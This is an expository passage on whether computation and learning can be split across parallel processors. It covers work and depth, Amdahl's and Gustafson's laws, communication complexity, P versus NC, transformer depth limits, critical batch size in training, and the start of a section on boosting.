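# Can intelligent computation be split across many parallel processors?

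## What does it mean to split a computation?

Parallel computation means using several processors at the same time on one task. A computation is a series of steps that leads from an input to an answer, and splitting it means giving different steps to different processors. Computer scientists have worked out over about sixty years how much time this saves and what overhead it adds. They had electronic machines in mind, but most of the arithmetic applies to anything that carries out steps. A "processor" can be a chip, an area of the brain, a person, or an AI agent, which is a running copy of an AI model that takes actions over many steps.

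It is harder to say whether intelligent work can be split as well as arithmetic can. Reasoning, learning and research all involve many steps, some of which have to wait for others. A large enough group of thinkers with modest ability can keep pace with one exceptional thinker if the waits are short. When the waits are long, the extra thinkers sit idle, and a fast or tightly connected system can do things in a given time that adding more thinkers cannot achieve. This argument is easier to follow with a few quantities that computer scientists distinguish, starting with total effort and elapsed time.

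### Three ways to divide a task

The simplest arrangement is duplication. Ten programmers hunt for the same fault without talking to each other, and the team stops when one of them finds it. If each has a 10% chance of finding it by evening, and their chances are independent, the team has a 65% chance. This works only if somebody can recognize the right answer and the attempts differ, because ten copies of a program that run the same steps on the same input will all fail if one does. Duplication also doesn't shorten any single attempt, so if no programmer can trace the fault in less than a week, ten of them still need at least a week.

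The designers of a weather model, by contrast, divide the atmosphere into blocks and give each block to one processor. At every time step, each processor updates its block, then sends the values along the block's borders to its neighbors, because weather moves between blocks. Each processor does only part of the work, but it depends on messages from its neighbors.

In a hierarchy, an orchestrator (a person or an agent) assigns parts of the task to others and combines the results, like an editor who commissions twelve chapters from twelve authors. This takes fewer messages because the authors may never speak to each other, but the editor has the difficult job of dividing the book sensibly and checking the chapters. Real organizations and AI systems mix all of these arrangements. For example, a team may delegate a question to three agents who each attempt all of it.

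### Work, serial depth and speedup

The work of a computation is the total number of steps it takes, summed over all processors. Its serial depth, also called span, is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Blelloch and Maggs, in *Parallel Algorithms*, illustrate both with the addition of 16 numbers. A person who keeps a running total performs 15 additions one after another. Eight people can instead add the numbers in pairs, which leaves eight numbers, then add those in pairs, and so on until one number is left. The work is still 15 additions, but the depth falls from 15 to 4.

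Speedup is the time one processor needs for a task divided by the time many processors need for the same task. Here it is 15/4, or 3.75. Eight people are less than eight times as fast as one because only four have work in the second round, two in the third and one in the last.

Work and depth together fix the running time within narrow limits. Write W for the work, D for the depth, P for the number of processors and T for the shortest time in which P processors can finish. If messages cost nothing, then, as Blumofe (2006) sets out,

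max(W/P, D) ≤ T ≤ W/P + D

The left side holds because P processors complete at most P steps per unit of time, and adding processors cannot speed up a chain of steps that must run in order. For the right side, suppose that no processor idles while a step is ready for it. In each unit of time, either all processors are busy or at least one is idle. All processors can be busy for at most W/P units, because by then they have completed all the work. When a processor is idle, every ready step is already running, so the longest remaining chain gets one step shorter. This can happen at most D times.

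Suppose a project has 100 hours of work, divided into one-hour pieces, and the longest chain of pieces that must be done in order takes 10 hours. Ten workers need at least 10 hours and at most 20 to finish it. In *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974), Brent proved a slightly tighter upper limit of D + (W − D)/P, where W is the total work, D is the length of the longest chain, and P is the number of workers. For this project, that limit is 19 hours.

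Where the project falls in that range depends on which jobs have to wait for others. If the other 90 hours of work are independent of the chain, one worker takes the chain, nine share the rest, and everybody finishes after 10 hours. But if the first nine hours of the chain have to come before anything else can start, nine workers wait while the tenth does them. That leaves 91 independent one-hour jobs, which take ten workers another ten hours, for a total of 19 hours.

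A thousand workers finish either version in 10 hours, and a million would take just as long. Blelloch and Maggs call the ratio of work to depth the parallelism. It is the highest speedup that any number of processors can give, and in this project it is 10. The thousand workers must also be paid for 10,000 hours, though they do only 100 hours of work. Blelloch and Maggs regard work as usually a more important measure of cost than depth, because a buyer of computing pays for processors multiplied by time. They make an exception for tasks such as weather forecasting, where a late result is useless.

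The step that puts the parts back together often adds depth that is easy to miss. A standard way to sort a list is to cut it in half, sort each half in the same way, and merge the results. Different processors can sort the two halves at the same time because the halves are independent. Sorting a million items takes roughly 20 million steps in total, but if one processor does each merge item by item, the merges along the longest chain take roughly 2 million, so the speedup can't exceed about ten. Blelloch and Maggs raise this limit, which comes from the method and not from sorting itself, by splitting the merges across processors as well.

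### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, argued against colleagues who thought that the single processor had reached its limits and that progress would come from connecting many. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs managed data, and that this work appeared to be sequential. A special-purpose machine might halve that share, but he thought it highly improbable that anyone could cut it by a factor of three. On those figures, parallel hardware could raise throughput by a factor of five to seven at most.

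His paper has no equations. The formula that now carries his name follows in two lines. Let one processor take one unit of time, of which a fraction s goes on steps that only one processor can do. With P processors the serial part still takes s, while the rest shrinks to (1 − s)/P. So

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/P)

As P grows, the second term in the denominator approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/s. If 5% of the computation is serial, a thousand processors give a speedup of 19.6, and the speedup stays below 20 however many more are added.

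Amdahl's law is closely related to Brent's bound. When s = D/W, Amdahl's formula gives the upper limit of 19 hours from the example above, because it assumes that every other processor waits while the serial part runs. If other work can run alongside the chain, a modest number of processors finishes sooner than the formula predicts. With very many processors the difference disappears, because the length of the chain determines the time in both cases.

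Two decades later, a group at Sandia National Laboratories reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors, for three practical problems in physics and engineering. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) recounts that newspapers took this as a disproof of Amdahl's law. Gustafson gave a more modest explanation in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988). Amdahl's formula holds the size of the problem fixed, but Gustafson argued that in practice people who get a bigger machine run a bigger problem, with a finer grid or more detail, and hold fixed the time they are willing to wait. In his experience, the parallel part of a program grew with the problem, while loading, input and output and other serial parts did not.

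His version therefore starts from the parallel run. If that run takes one unit of time and a fraction s′ of it is serial, a single processor would need s′ + (1 − s′)P to do the same enlarged job, and so

scaled speedup = P − (P − 1)s′

| Processors | Same problem, 5% serial (Amdahl) | Enlarged problem, 5% serial (Gustafson) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 |
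| 10,000 | 19.96 | 9,500 |

The columns differ because "5%" has a different meaning in each. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that Gustafson measures the serial part as a percentage of the running time on many processors, while Amdahl measures it as a percentage of the running time on one. In the row for 1,000 processors, Gustafson's serial part would take only about 0.005% of a single processor's time on the enlarged problem. With that figure, Amdahl's formula also gives 950.

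Whether Amdahl's or Gustafson's law applies depends on what the user wants from the extra processors. Amdahl's applies to a forecaster who wants the same forecast sooner, and Gustafson's to one who wants a more detailed forecast in the same time. Gustafson overstated his case when he wrote that only academic researchers run a problem of fixed size on varying numbers of processors. HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) notes that some users have problems that do not grow, so only the fixed-size speedup matters to them. Enlarging a problem can also increase its serial depth. Gustafson lists the number of time steps among the things that users increase on a larger machine, but each step needs the result of the previous one, so adding steps lengthens the chain of calculations that must run in order.

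### What messages cost

Brent explicitly ignores the time processors spend communicating, which simplifies his theorems but makes large groups of processors look more efficient than they are. Blelloch and Maggs distinguish between latency in real networks, the time a message takes to arrive, and bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can send data. Latency can lengthen the chain. If each of the ten steps in the example project falls to a different worker, and each of the nine handovers takes half an hour, the 10-hour chain becomes 14.5 hours. Coordination also requires extra hardware. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing one memory would require 2.2 times the hardware of one, because of the switching between them, but would deliver only 1.8 times the performance, because they would interfere with each other.

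A better network reduces this overhead, but the problem itself requires some communication that no engineering can remove. Yao's 1979 paper, *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing*, gives a way to measure that requirement. Two people each hold a number that the other cannot see, and they want to compute a function of both. They send each other single bits, and the measure is the smallest number of bits that always suffices. Any computation they do on their own is not counted. Kun (2014), in *the complexity of communication*, illustrates this by placing the two people on distant planets, where every message is hard to send.

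The number of bits the two people must exchange varies greatly with the function. Yao points out that they need only one bit to find out whether the sum of their numbers is odd or even, because once the first person reports whether her number is odd, the second can work out the answer. If each person instead holds a string of n bits and they want to know whether the strings are identical, one of them could send the whole string, which takes n bits, and no method that is always right can use fewer.

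The proof is by counting. There are 2ⁿ possible strings, but a method that uses fewer than n bits allows fewer than 2ⁿ different conversations. So there must be two different strings, x and y, such that the conversation when both people hold x is the same as when both hold y. If the first person holds x and the second holds y, she sees the messages she would see if both held x, and he sees the messages he would see if both held y. Both therefore respond as they would in those cases, and they wrongly conclude that their strings are identical.

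If the two people can accept a small chance of error, they can compare their strings by sending far fewer bits. Suppose each string is a million bits long, and treat it as a number. The first person picks a prime at random from the first 100 million primes, divides her number by it, and sends the prime and the remainder, which take about 62 bits. The second person divides his number by the same prime and compares remainders. If the strings are identical, the remainders always match. If the strings differ, the remainders match only when the prime divides the difference between the two numbers, which has at most a million prime factors. The chance of a mistake is therefore at most 1 in 100, and repeating the test with a second random prime reduces it to at most 1 in 10,000.

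Randomness does not always help this much. Suppose two people want to know whether their calendars have a free hour in common. Even if they accept a small risk of error, the number of bits they must exchange in the worst case grows in proportion to the length of the calendars. If the data for a question like this is divided among processors, they must then send each other a large part of it.

AI agents can also receive the right messages and fail to use them. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 30 tasks by how much communication they require and divided the data for each among groups of agents. With two agents running the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the success rate was 15% to 49% below that of a single agent with all the data. With fifty agents, it was 80% to 100% below on the tasks with harder communication patterns. The number of bits that must be exchanged is therefore only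 a lower bound on the overhead of coordination, and these agents' overhead was well above it. In these tests the single agent could hold the whole input, so dividing it had little benefit, and newer models may coordinate better.

### Pieces that must come in order

Dividing a task into many pieces does not always let many workers finish it sooner. Suppose you take a number, apply a complicated scrambling rule to it, apply the rule to the result, and continue a million times. A different person could do each step, knowing only the rule and the number handed over. But each step needs the result of the one before, so only one person can work at a time. Because handovers take time, the million people would finish later than one person working alone.

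Decomposition is about how small the pieces of a computation are, while parallelism is about how many of them can run at the same time. Small pieces are useful even when they have to run in order, because a worker with a short memory can handle them and someone else can check them one by one.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with Sudoku. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle. More processors speed up the stack because they can fill in many blanks independently, but they help less with the hard puzzle, where each blank depends on others. Machine-learning researchers commonly report computation as a single total, which doesn't show this difference.

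The paper also claims that no algorithm can shortcut the hard puzzle, which is too strong for a nine-by-nine grid. Nine processors could each guess a different digit for one blank and follow up the consequences. This would shorten the chain, but most of their work would be wasted. Other chains can be shortened without wasting work. The running total of 16 numbers took 15 steps in a row, but the numbers can be added in pairs instead because grouping does not affect a sum. If the rule in the million-step example were "double it" instead of a scramble, a little algebra would replace most of the steps. A chain in one method is therefore weak evidence that every method needs one. Showing that a problem is inherently serial requires an argument about all possible methods.

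## Are there problems that more processors cannot speed up?

Most computer scientists believe so, but nobody has proved it for any problem that one processor can solve in reasonable time. Theorists have found a large family of problems for which a fast parallel method for any one would give a fast parallel method for all the others.

### P and NC

Theorists study how running time grows with the size of the input, n. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Considering only yes-or-no problems loses little generality, because ten yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one of 1,024 answers.

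The class NC contains the problems that many processors can solve dramatically faster than one. For an input of size n, the number of processors may grow polynomially (as a fixed power of n), but the time may grow only polylogarithmically (as a fixed power of log n). For a million items, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so a method that takes (log n)² steps finishes in about 400, while one processor needs a million steps just to read the input. Addition, sorting and matrix multiplication all have methods of this kind. Every problem in NC is also in P, the class of problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time, because one processor can do the work of all the others in turn. No one knows whether P contains any problems outside NC.

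Theorists usually describe a parallel method as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. The number of gates corresponds to the work, and the longest path from input to output is the serial depth. Each input size needs its own circuit, so a designer could spend years finding a clever one and then count only the time it takes to run. Liu and colleagues, whose paper on serial scaling supplied the Sudoku example, rule this out in the usual way, by requiring that a simple procedure can generate the circuit.

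### The circuit value problem

A problem in P is P-complete if a simple, highly parallel procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. Anyone who found a polylogarithmic method for one P-complete problem could therefore use it to solve every problem in P quickly, so P would equal NC.

The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find a circuit's output bit from its diagram and input bits. Ladner proved it P-complete in 1975. One processor can order the gates so that each comes after the gates it reads from, then evaluate them one by one. Many processors can evaluate a whole layer at a time, which is quick if the circuit has few layers, but a circuit with a million gates may have 100,000 layers.

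Evaluating a circuit is P-complete because a circuit can reproduce the run of any polynomial-time program, with one band of gates for each time step. Each band computes the contents of the machine's memory after a step from the contents before it. Every band has the same pattern, so many processors can construct the bands in parallel. A way to evaluate deep circuits in polylogarithmic time would therefore reduce every polynomial-time computation to polylogarithmic time, which few theorists expect.

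### Chains that fold and chains that seem not to

Liu and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that a problem is probably inherently serial if it looks like a long chain of gates, each easy to compute from the ones before, but some problems that fit this description can be split across processors. Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under one of them, and a list gives a million shuffles of the cups. Someone who follows the ball takes a million steps. But two successive shuffles amount to a single rearrangement of the five cups, which can be worked out without knowing where the ball is. Many people can therefore combine pairs of shuffles at the same time, and after 20 rounds a single rearrangement is left. The total work grows only about fivefold, because each combination tracks five cups instead of one.

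Pairing works here because the ball has only five possible positions. Combining steps in advance requires knowing what each step does to every possible state. For the cups, that takes a table with five entries, but if each step changes a row of 100 bits, the table needs about 10³⁰. Pairing could also shorten a circuit that passed only a single bit from layer to layer, however deep it was. The circuits that seem hard to shorten this way are deep and also pass a lot of information between layers.

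Some calculations have a shortcut that only a person with extra information can use. One example is to square a number, keep the remainder after division by some large number M, and repeat a million times. Cryptographers use such chains to force a delay, because nobody knows a general way to skip ahead. With M = 77 and a start of 2, ten squarings give 16. A person who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can find this faster. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and the remainders of powers of 2 after division by 77 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps. Since 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, the answer is 2⁴, or 16. If M has hundreds of digits and its factors are secret, anyone who doesn't know them seems to have to do the squarings in order.

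### Hard problems that divide well

A problem can be very hard without being serial. For example, a logic puzzle with 100 yes-or-no unknowns and a list of conditions they must satisfy has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible combinations. If each combination had its own processor, they could all be checked at once, and combining the results in pairs would show in 100 rounds whether any had succeeded. Brute-force search therefore has enormous work and very small depth. A billion processors that each check a billion combinations per second would need about 40,000 years, and two billion would need half as long. In the circuit value problem, by contrast, one laptop can evaluate a million gates in a moment, but adding a second laptop may hardly help.

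Liu and colleagues define every problem outside NC as inherently serial. Taken strictly, this definition would include many brute-force problems. They add that the main obstacle for problems beyond P is the exponential amount of work, so it is clearer to reserve the term for problems in P.

Brute force can also parallelize any chain of steps. Processors can guess every possible sequence of intermediate results in advance and check all the steps at the same time. But if each step has two possible outcomes, a chain of 40 steps requires about a trillion guesses, and 100 steps about 10³⁰. NC excludes this by allowing only polynomially many processors.

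The same distinction applies to arguments about the limits of AI in mathematics. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, argue that settling open questions is inherently difficult for any computer, because finding a proof involves an unbounded search. They describe the AI successes of the time as refined ways of generating and testing candidates. This description fits the more recent proofs discussed below less well, but where it does fit, the work divides easily because different processors can test different candidates.

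### Why nobody has a proof

*Quantum precomputation* (2025) traces the question of whether P equals NC to 1981 and notes that lower bounds on depth have not improved beyond about 3 log n in over 30 years. That bound comes from Håstad's work on formulas, which are circuits that never reuse an intermediate result. A circuit of depth d with two-input gates can be unrolled into a formula of size at most 2ᵈ. Håstad proved that a certain easy function needs formulas of size about n³, so its circuits need a depth of about 3 log n, or about 60 layers for a million input bits. Separating P from NC would require showing that some problem in P needs depth that outgrows every fixed power of log n.

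Theorists know just as little about how many gates a problem needs. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best proven lower bound for any function in P was about 3.5 gates per input bit, so nobody had ruled out that four gates per input bit are enough for everything in P.

AI companies announced several results in 2026 that concern neighboring questions:

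- OpenAI and Anthropic each said that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that some search problems require trying nearly every possible answer. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that three leading researchers were helping to organize an independent review. Chukhin and colleagues already treat OpenAI's algorithm as a breakthrough. It would reduce the work of a hard search, but it does not show that any problem in P needs great depth.
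- Both companies published proofs that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the famous claim that P differs from NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) says that both proofs come in a form that software can check, but that no full review by human mathematicians was on record. The result leaves parallelism untouched, because theorists have known since 1983 that every family of polynomials in VP has shallow circuits.
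- Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes an unverified argument, which two researchers noticed inside a long OpenAI preprint, that checking a list for duplicates takes more than any fixed number of gates per input bit. If it holds, it overtakes the 3.5n bound. But the task itself parallelizes well, since processors can sort the list together and then compare neighbors.

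None of these results settles whether P equals NC.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues apply this theory to machine learning. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis holds that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and modeling changing systems, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They call a problem parallel if it belongs to the class TC, whose circuits have polynomially many gates and polylogarithmic depth. These circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. TC is the same class as NC, because a tree of ordinary gates can count the 1s among n inputs in about log n layers. Replacing every majority gate with such a tree multiplies the depth by about log n, which keeps it polylogarithmic.

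The paper names four kinds of problem as inherently serial, and the support for them varies a great deal.

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all update at once, each based on its own state and its neighbors' states. For some rules, predicting a cell far in the future is P-complete. One is Rule 110, which is defined by just eight entries. These predictions are inherently serial if P differs from NC, but other equally short rules have shortcuts. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 when exactly one of its two neighbors is 1. After 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps, it is 1 when exactly one of the two original cells 1,048,576 places to its left and right was 1.

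**Many-body mechanics.** Fredkin and Toffoli showed in 1982 that billiard balls bouncing off each other and off walls can carry out any computation. A method that predicts the positions of balls in any arrangement must therefore be able to evaluate any circuit. The result depends on carefully arranged balls, and a physicist who wants only the pressure of a gas need not follow each molecule. Liu and colleagues extend the point to video. A model that keeps track of every object can compute the next frame with little work, but if it loses track of an object that moves out of view, it has to replay events from the last reliable observation.

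**Sequential decisions.** The paper proves a new theorem about an artificial game. The player sees a circuit of AND and OR gates with its input, and a chain of gates that all output 1. The player takes a gate from one of them, and the other disappears. The player then collects more gates and scores the depth of the deepest one if all of them output 1, and zero otherwise. A good first choice requires a rough estimate of how deep the 1s reach in the circuit, and Kirousis and Spirakis proved in 1988 that computing even a rough estimate is P-complete. If a parallel method could play well, running it against chains of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on at the same time would give the estimate, based on the length at which its choice switches. So if P differs from NC, every parallel method does arbitrarily badly in some version of the game.

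The theorem does not show that ordinary decisions resemble the game. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a network with 8 layers of width 256 controlled a simulated humanoid better than one with 4 layers of width 4,096. The result fits the hypothesis, but one control task cannot show how common such cases are.

The argument that more processors cannot speed up some mathematical questions rests on an analogy. A grade-school word problem has a graph of quantities that depend on each other, which resembles an arithmetic version of the circuit value problem, a P-complete problem. But many word problems use each intermediate quantity only once, which makes them ordinary arithmetic expressions. Brent (1974) proved that parallel processors can evaluate any such expression in time proportional to the logarithm of its length. The analogy does not cover the harder part of advanced mathematics,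 which is usually finding the right approach.

Liu and colleagues state the main limits of their claims. The claims concern the worst case, so a parallel method may handle most instances that arise in practice. It may also be possible to compute an approximate answer in parallel when the exact answer cannot be computed that way, although the game above shows that this does not always work.

### What one pass of a transformer can compute

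A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them all at once through a fixed number of layers. At each position in the text, a layer combines information from other positions and transforms the result. Longer text makes the layers wider but doesn't add more of them, so a model with 96 layers uses the same 96 whether the text has ten tokens or 30,000.

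Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a single pass through a transformer stays within TC⁰, the part of TC in which depth is constant. Each layer consists mostly of sums and products of many numbers of limited precision. Majority gates can compute these in a constant number of steps, so a fixed stack of layers also has constant depth. Following the five cups through a list of shuffles appears to require depth that grows with the logarithm of the list's length. If it does, no fixed transformer can do it in one pass for lists of every length. Liu and colleagues call transformers "provably incapable" of solving inherently serial problems in general, which is too strong, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P.

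The result is also less restrictive in practice than it seems. Combining a million shuffles in pairs takes 20 rounds, so 96 layers could be enough if each round fits into a few layers and the model learns the pairing method in training. The limit is much tighter for a chain of 10,000 steps that cannot be combined this way.

A model can do more sequential computation by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Each new token takes another full pass through the model, which can use everything written so far. A 96-layer model reads 32,768 tokens in 96 sequential steps, but it needs about 3.1 million steps to write the same number. Given a circuit, it could write down the value of one gate at a time, looking up earlier values as needed. Liu and colleagues cite proofs from 2023 and 2024, including those by Li and colleagues and by Merrill and Sabharwal, that a transformer allowed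 polynomially many written steps can solve every problem in P. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training will find them.

Looping the same layers several times also adds depth without adding text. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that about log n repetitions let a transformer solve problems in TC¹, the class of logarithmic depth that includes the cups. Padding the input with blank tokens adds width instead, because it gives the network more positions to compute in but no more layers. With polynomially many blanks, a single pass is still in TC⁰. A looped transformer can get beyond NC only if the number of loops grows faster than every fixed power of log n.

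Running many steps in sequence does not guarantee greater depth. State-space models such as Mamba keep a running summary of the text, but they update it by linear rules that combine in pairs, much as the shuffles do. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. Liu and colleagues prove that if one denoising pass is in TC⁰, the whole process solves only TC⁰ problems, however many steps it takes. This holds because a constant number of steps gives the right answer more than half the time, and a majority vote over parallel runs removes the remaining errors. The proof assumes a well-trained model and a set of solutions whose dimension does not grow with the problem.

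### Distance and wiring

The definition of NC leaves out the distance between processors. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimeters in a nanosecond. Suppose each processor, with its wiring and cooling, fills one cubic centimeter. A million of them make a cube one meter wide, which light crosses in 3.3 nanoseconds, or ten cycles of a 3-gigahertz clock. If distance is ignored, 10¹⁸ processors can add 10¹⁸ numbers in 60 rounds, but they would fill a cube ten kilometers wide, which light takes 100,000 cycles to cross.

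If an answer depends on data from every processor, some signals must travel a distance comparable to the machine's width. The time therefore grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of processors, which eventually outgrows any power of the logarithm. If engineers have to spread the processors over a surface to remove heat, the time grows as the square root. So, strictly speaking, no physical machine achieves polylogarithmic time on ever larger inputs. A single processor with a huge memory has a similar problem, because it must fetch data from far away.

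Distance matters most when a chain of steps runs back and forth between faraway places. If a chain of a million steps alternates between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, the signals alone take about 56 minutes even at the speed of light. At that speed, a million trips across a chip one centimeter wide take 33 microseconds.

### Does worst-case theory matter in practice?

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern, argues that theorems about ever larger inputs may be a poor guide to what an intelligent system can do. It replies to critics such as Ramez Naam, who reasoned that extra computing power will bring AI small gains because real problems become difficult so quickly. The essay is about total work and mostly about search problems, so its arguments do not necessarily apply to serial depth.

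P-completeness is a worst-case property, and the cases that arise in practice may be much easier to divide. Finding the shortest tour through many cities is also intractable in the worst case, yet planners have solved cases with up to 85,900 cities exactly and have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05% of the best possible length. People can also change the problem. Gwern gives the example of a warehouse whose owner marks the floor so that robots can read their position instead of reconstructing it from a long chain of past movements.

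Gwern's appeal to greater resources works less well. A powerful agent can buy more computers or run more copies of itself, which helps with brute-force search but does not shorten a chain of dependent steps. Better code and specialized hardware can help by making each step faster, and Gwern notes that they sometimes improve performance by several orders of magnitude. This favors whoever has the fastest steps over whoever has the most processors. Small leads can also matter a lot. By Gwern's estimate, the best chess program of 2016 would have won about 94% of games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, but 99.8% of five-game matches.

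A problem labeled "inherently serial" may still gain a great deal from more processors. A simulation of a billion particles over a million time steps may have no way to skip steps. But if each particle interacts only with its neighbors, a billion processors can divide the particles like the blocks of the weather model, and the speedup could approach a billion, ignoring communication time. Conversely, membership in NC may have no practical value, since a method that needs n³ processors would require 10¹⁸ of them for an input of a million items. The shortest possible running time for the best known method is its depth multiplied by the time each step takes. If that exceeds the deadline, more processors will not help, whether or not P equals NC.

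## Can learning be split across processors?

Much of learning can be split across processors. Companies now train a single model on hundreds of thousands of chips at once. But a model learns through a long series of small corrections, each starting from the model the previous one produced. More chips make each correction faster and more accurate, but they cannot replace the long series with one big correction.

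A neural network's behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. In each step of training, a program runs the network on a batch of examples, such as passages of text, and measures its average error, called the loss. It then works backward through the layers to find how fast the loss would change as each parameter increased. The list of these rates is called the gradient. The program shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, completing one update, and moves on to the next batch.

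### Cutting up the batch and the model

In data parallelism, copies of the model work on different examples. Suppose a batch has 1,024 passages, and eight GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) each hold a full copy. Each GPU computes the gradient for 128 passages. The GPUs then average their gradients and all apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one GPU had processed the whole batch.

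For the averaging, each GPU must receive fewer than two numbers per parameter, however many copies there are. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, derive the amount as 2(N − 1)/N, where N is the number of copies. This is 1.75 with eight copies and just under 2 with 8,000.

A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers also split the model itself. Tensor parallelism splits each layer's table of parameters across GPUs. Each GPU computes part of the layer's output, and the GPUs combine their parts before the next layer can start. Because they exchange messages inside every layer, they need to be close together. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a different group of layers, as on an assembly line. Each GPU passes its output to the next and starts on another part of the batch. This requires fewer messages but leaves some GPUs idle while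 the line fills and empties. Some models also contain alternative blocks called experts, which can be placed on different GPUs, and each token goes to only a few of them.

In all of these methods, a layer must still wait for the output of the layer before it, and an update must wait for the parameters from the previous update. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters, went through about 235,000 updates. If a model with 96 layers trains for that many updates, and each update runs forward and then backward through the layers, it must do about 45 million layer computations one after another.

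### Why larger batches stop helping

The obvious way to use more chips is to enlarge the batch and make fewer, better updates. This works up to a point, and McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) explained the limit by the noise in the gradient in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. The gradient differs from example to example, so the gradient of a batch only estimates the gradient over all the data. Averaging B examples divides the variance of the estimate by B. The noise scale is the batch size at which the remaining noise is as large as the gradient being estimated.

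Suppose the noise scale is 10,000 examples. By their formula, an update from a batch of 100 makes about 1% of the progress that an update from a perfect gradient would. A batch of 10,000 makes 50%, and a batch of a million makes 99%. Going from 100 to 10,000 examples therefore lets one update replace about 50, but going from 10,000 to a million lets one update replace only about two.

Over a whole training run, this leads to a trade-off between steps and data. Let S be the number of steps needed to reach a given loss and E the number of examples. S_min is the fewest steps that would suffice with enormous batches, and E_min is the fewest examples that would suffice with tiny ones. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min/S_min. Then

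S/S_min = 1 + B_crit/B

E/E_min = 1 + B/B_crit

| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| B_crit/9 | 10 | 1.11 |
| B_crit | 2 | 2 |
| 9 B_crit | 1.11 | 10 |
| 99 B_crit | 1.01 | 100 |

At the critical batch size, a training run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum data. At nine times that size, it takes 44% fewer steps but needs five times as much data, and so five times as much computation.

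Multiplying the first equation by S_min gives S = S_min + E_min/B. This has the same form as the upper limit on parallel running time, D + W/P. The minimum number of examples, E_min, corresponds to the work W, and the minimum number of steps, S_min, corresponds to the serial depth D, which no batch size can reduce.

McCandlish and colleagues admit that their derivation rests on "many unfounded assumptions", but in eight tasks the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within a factor of ten. The noise scale ranged from tens of thousands of examples for image recognition to millions for an agent that played the video game Dota 2. It also grew during training, because the signal weakens as the model runs out of easy improvements.

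### How the critical batch size grows

Recent measurements in language models suggest that the critical batch size depends mostly on the amount of training data. *Power Lines* (2025) finds that it grows as a power of the number of training tokens, D. It also cites an earlier fit of 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, for a model with 302 million parameters, and reports that model size made little difference when the data stayed fixed. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise attributes the growth mainly to the number of training tokens.

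By that fit, the critical batch size is about 1.1 million tokens for a run on 10 billion tokens and about 10 million for a run on a trillion. At those batch sizes, the smaller run would make about 8,700 updates and the larger about 100,000. Training on a hundred times as much data therefore allows more parallelism, because the batch can be almost nine times larger, but it also requires more than eleven times as many updates, which must be made one after another.

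The exact numbers depend on the training recipe. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a small model on 10.4 billion tokens with batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The lowest achievable loss varied by no more than 0.004 across these batch sizes, so the paper places them all below the critical size, whereas the earlier fit would put the critical size at about 1.2 million tokens. The paper uses a different optimizer and defines the critical size loosely, as the point where larger batches start to harm the loss significantly.

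Using a single batch size for the whole run also wastes some of the available parallelism. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the critical size during the training of two open models, OLMo 1B and 7B. It was near zero at the start, rose quickly and then leveled off, in much the same way for both models. When the researchers started with small batches and enlarged them as the critical size grew, OLMo 1B reached a slightly lower loss in 43% fewer updates.

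The critical batch size is also different from the optimal one. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) explains that the optimal size concerns the model's final performance, while the critical size concerns the trade-off between data and training time. A company in a hurry may reasonably choose a batch larger than the optimal size.

### What theorists have proved

These curves describe particular ways of training, so they don't rule out a better algorithm that needs far fewer rounds. Theorists have shown that no such algorithm exists for two kinds of learning, but neither result covers neural networks.

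Boosting builds an accurate classifier out of poor ones. A weak learner is a procedure that produces classifiers slightly better than chance, with accuracy ½ + γ. Each round, the booster runs the weak learner and then gives more weight to the examples that the resulting classifier got wrong. At the end, all the classifiers vote. AdaBoost, the standard method, needs on the order of (1/γ²) ln m rounds for m training examples. With 55% accuracy and a million examples, that is about 5,500 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

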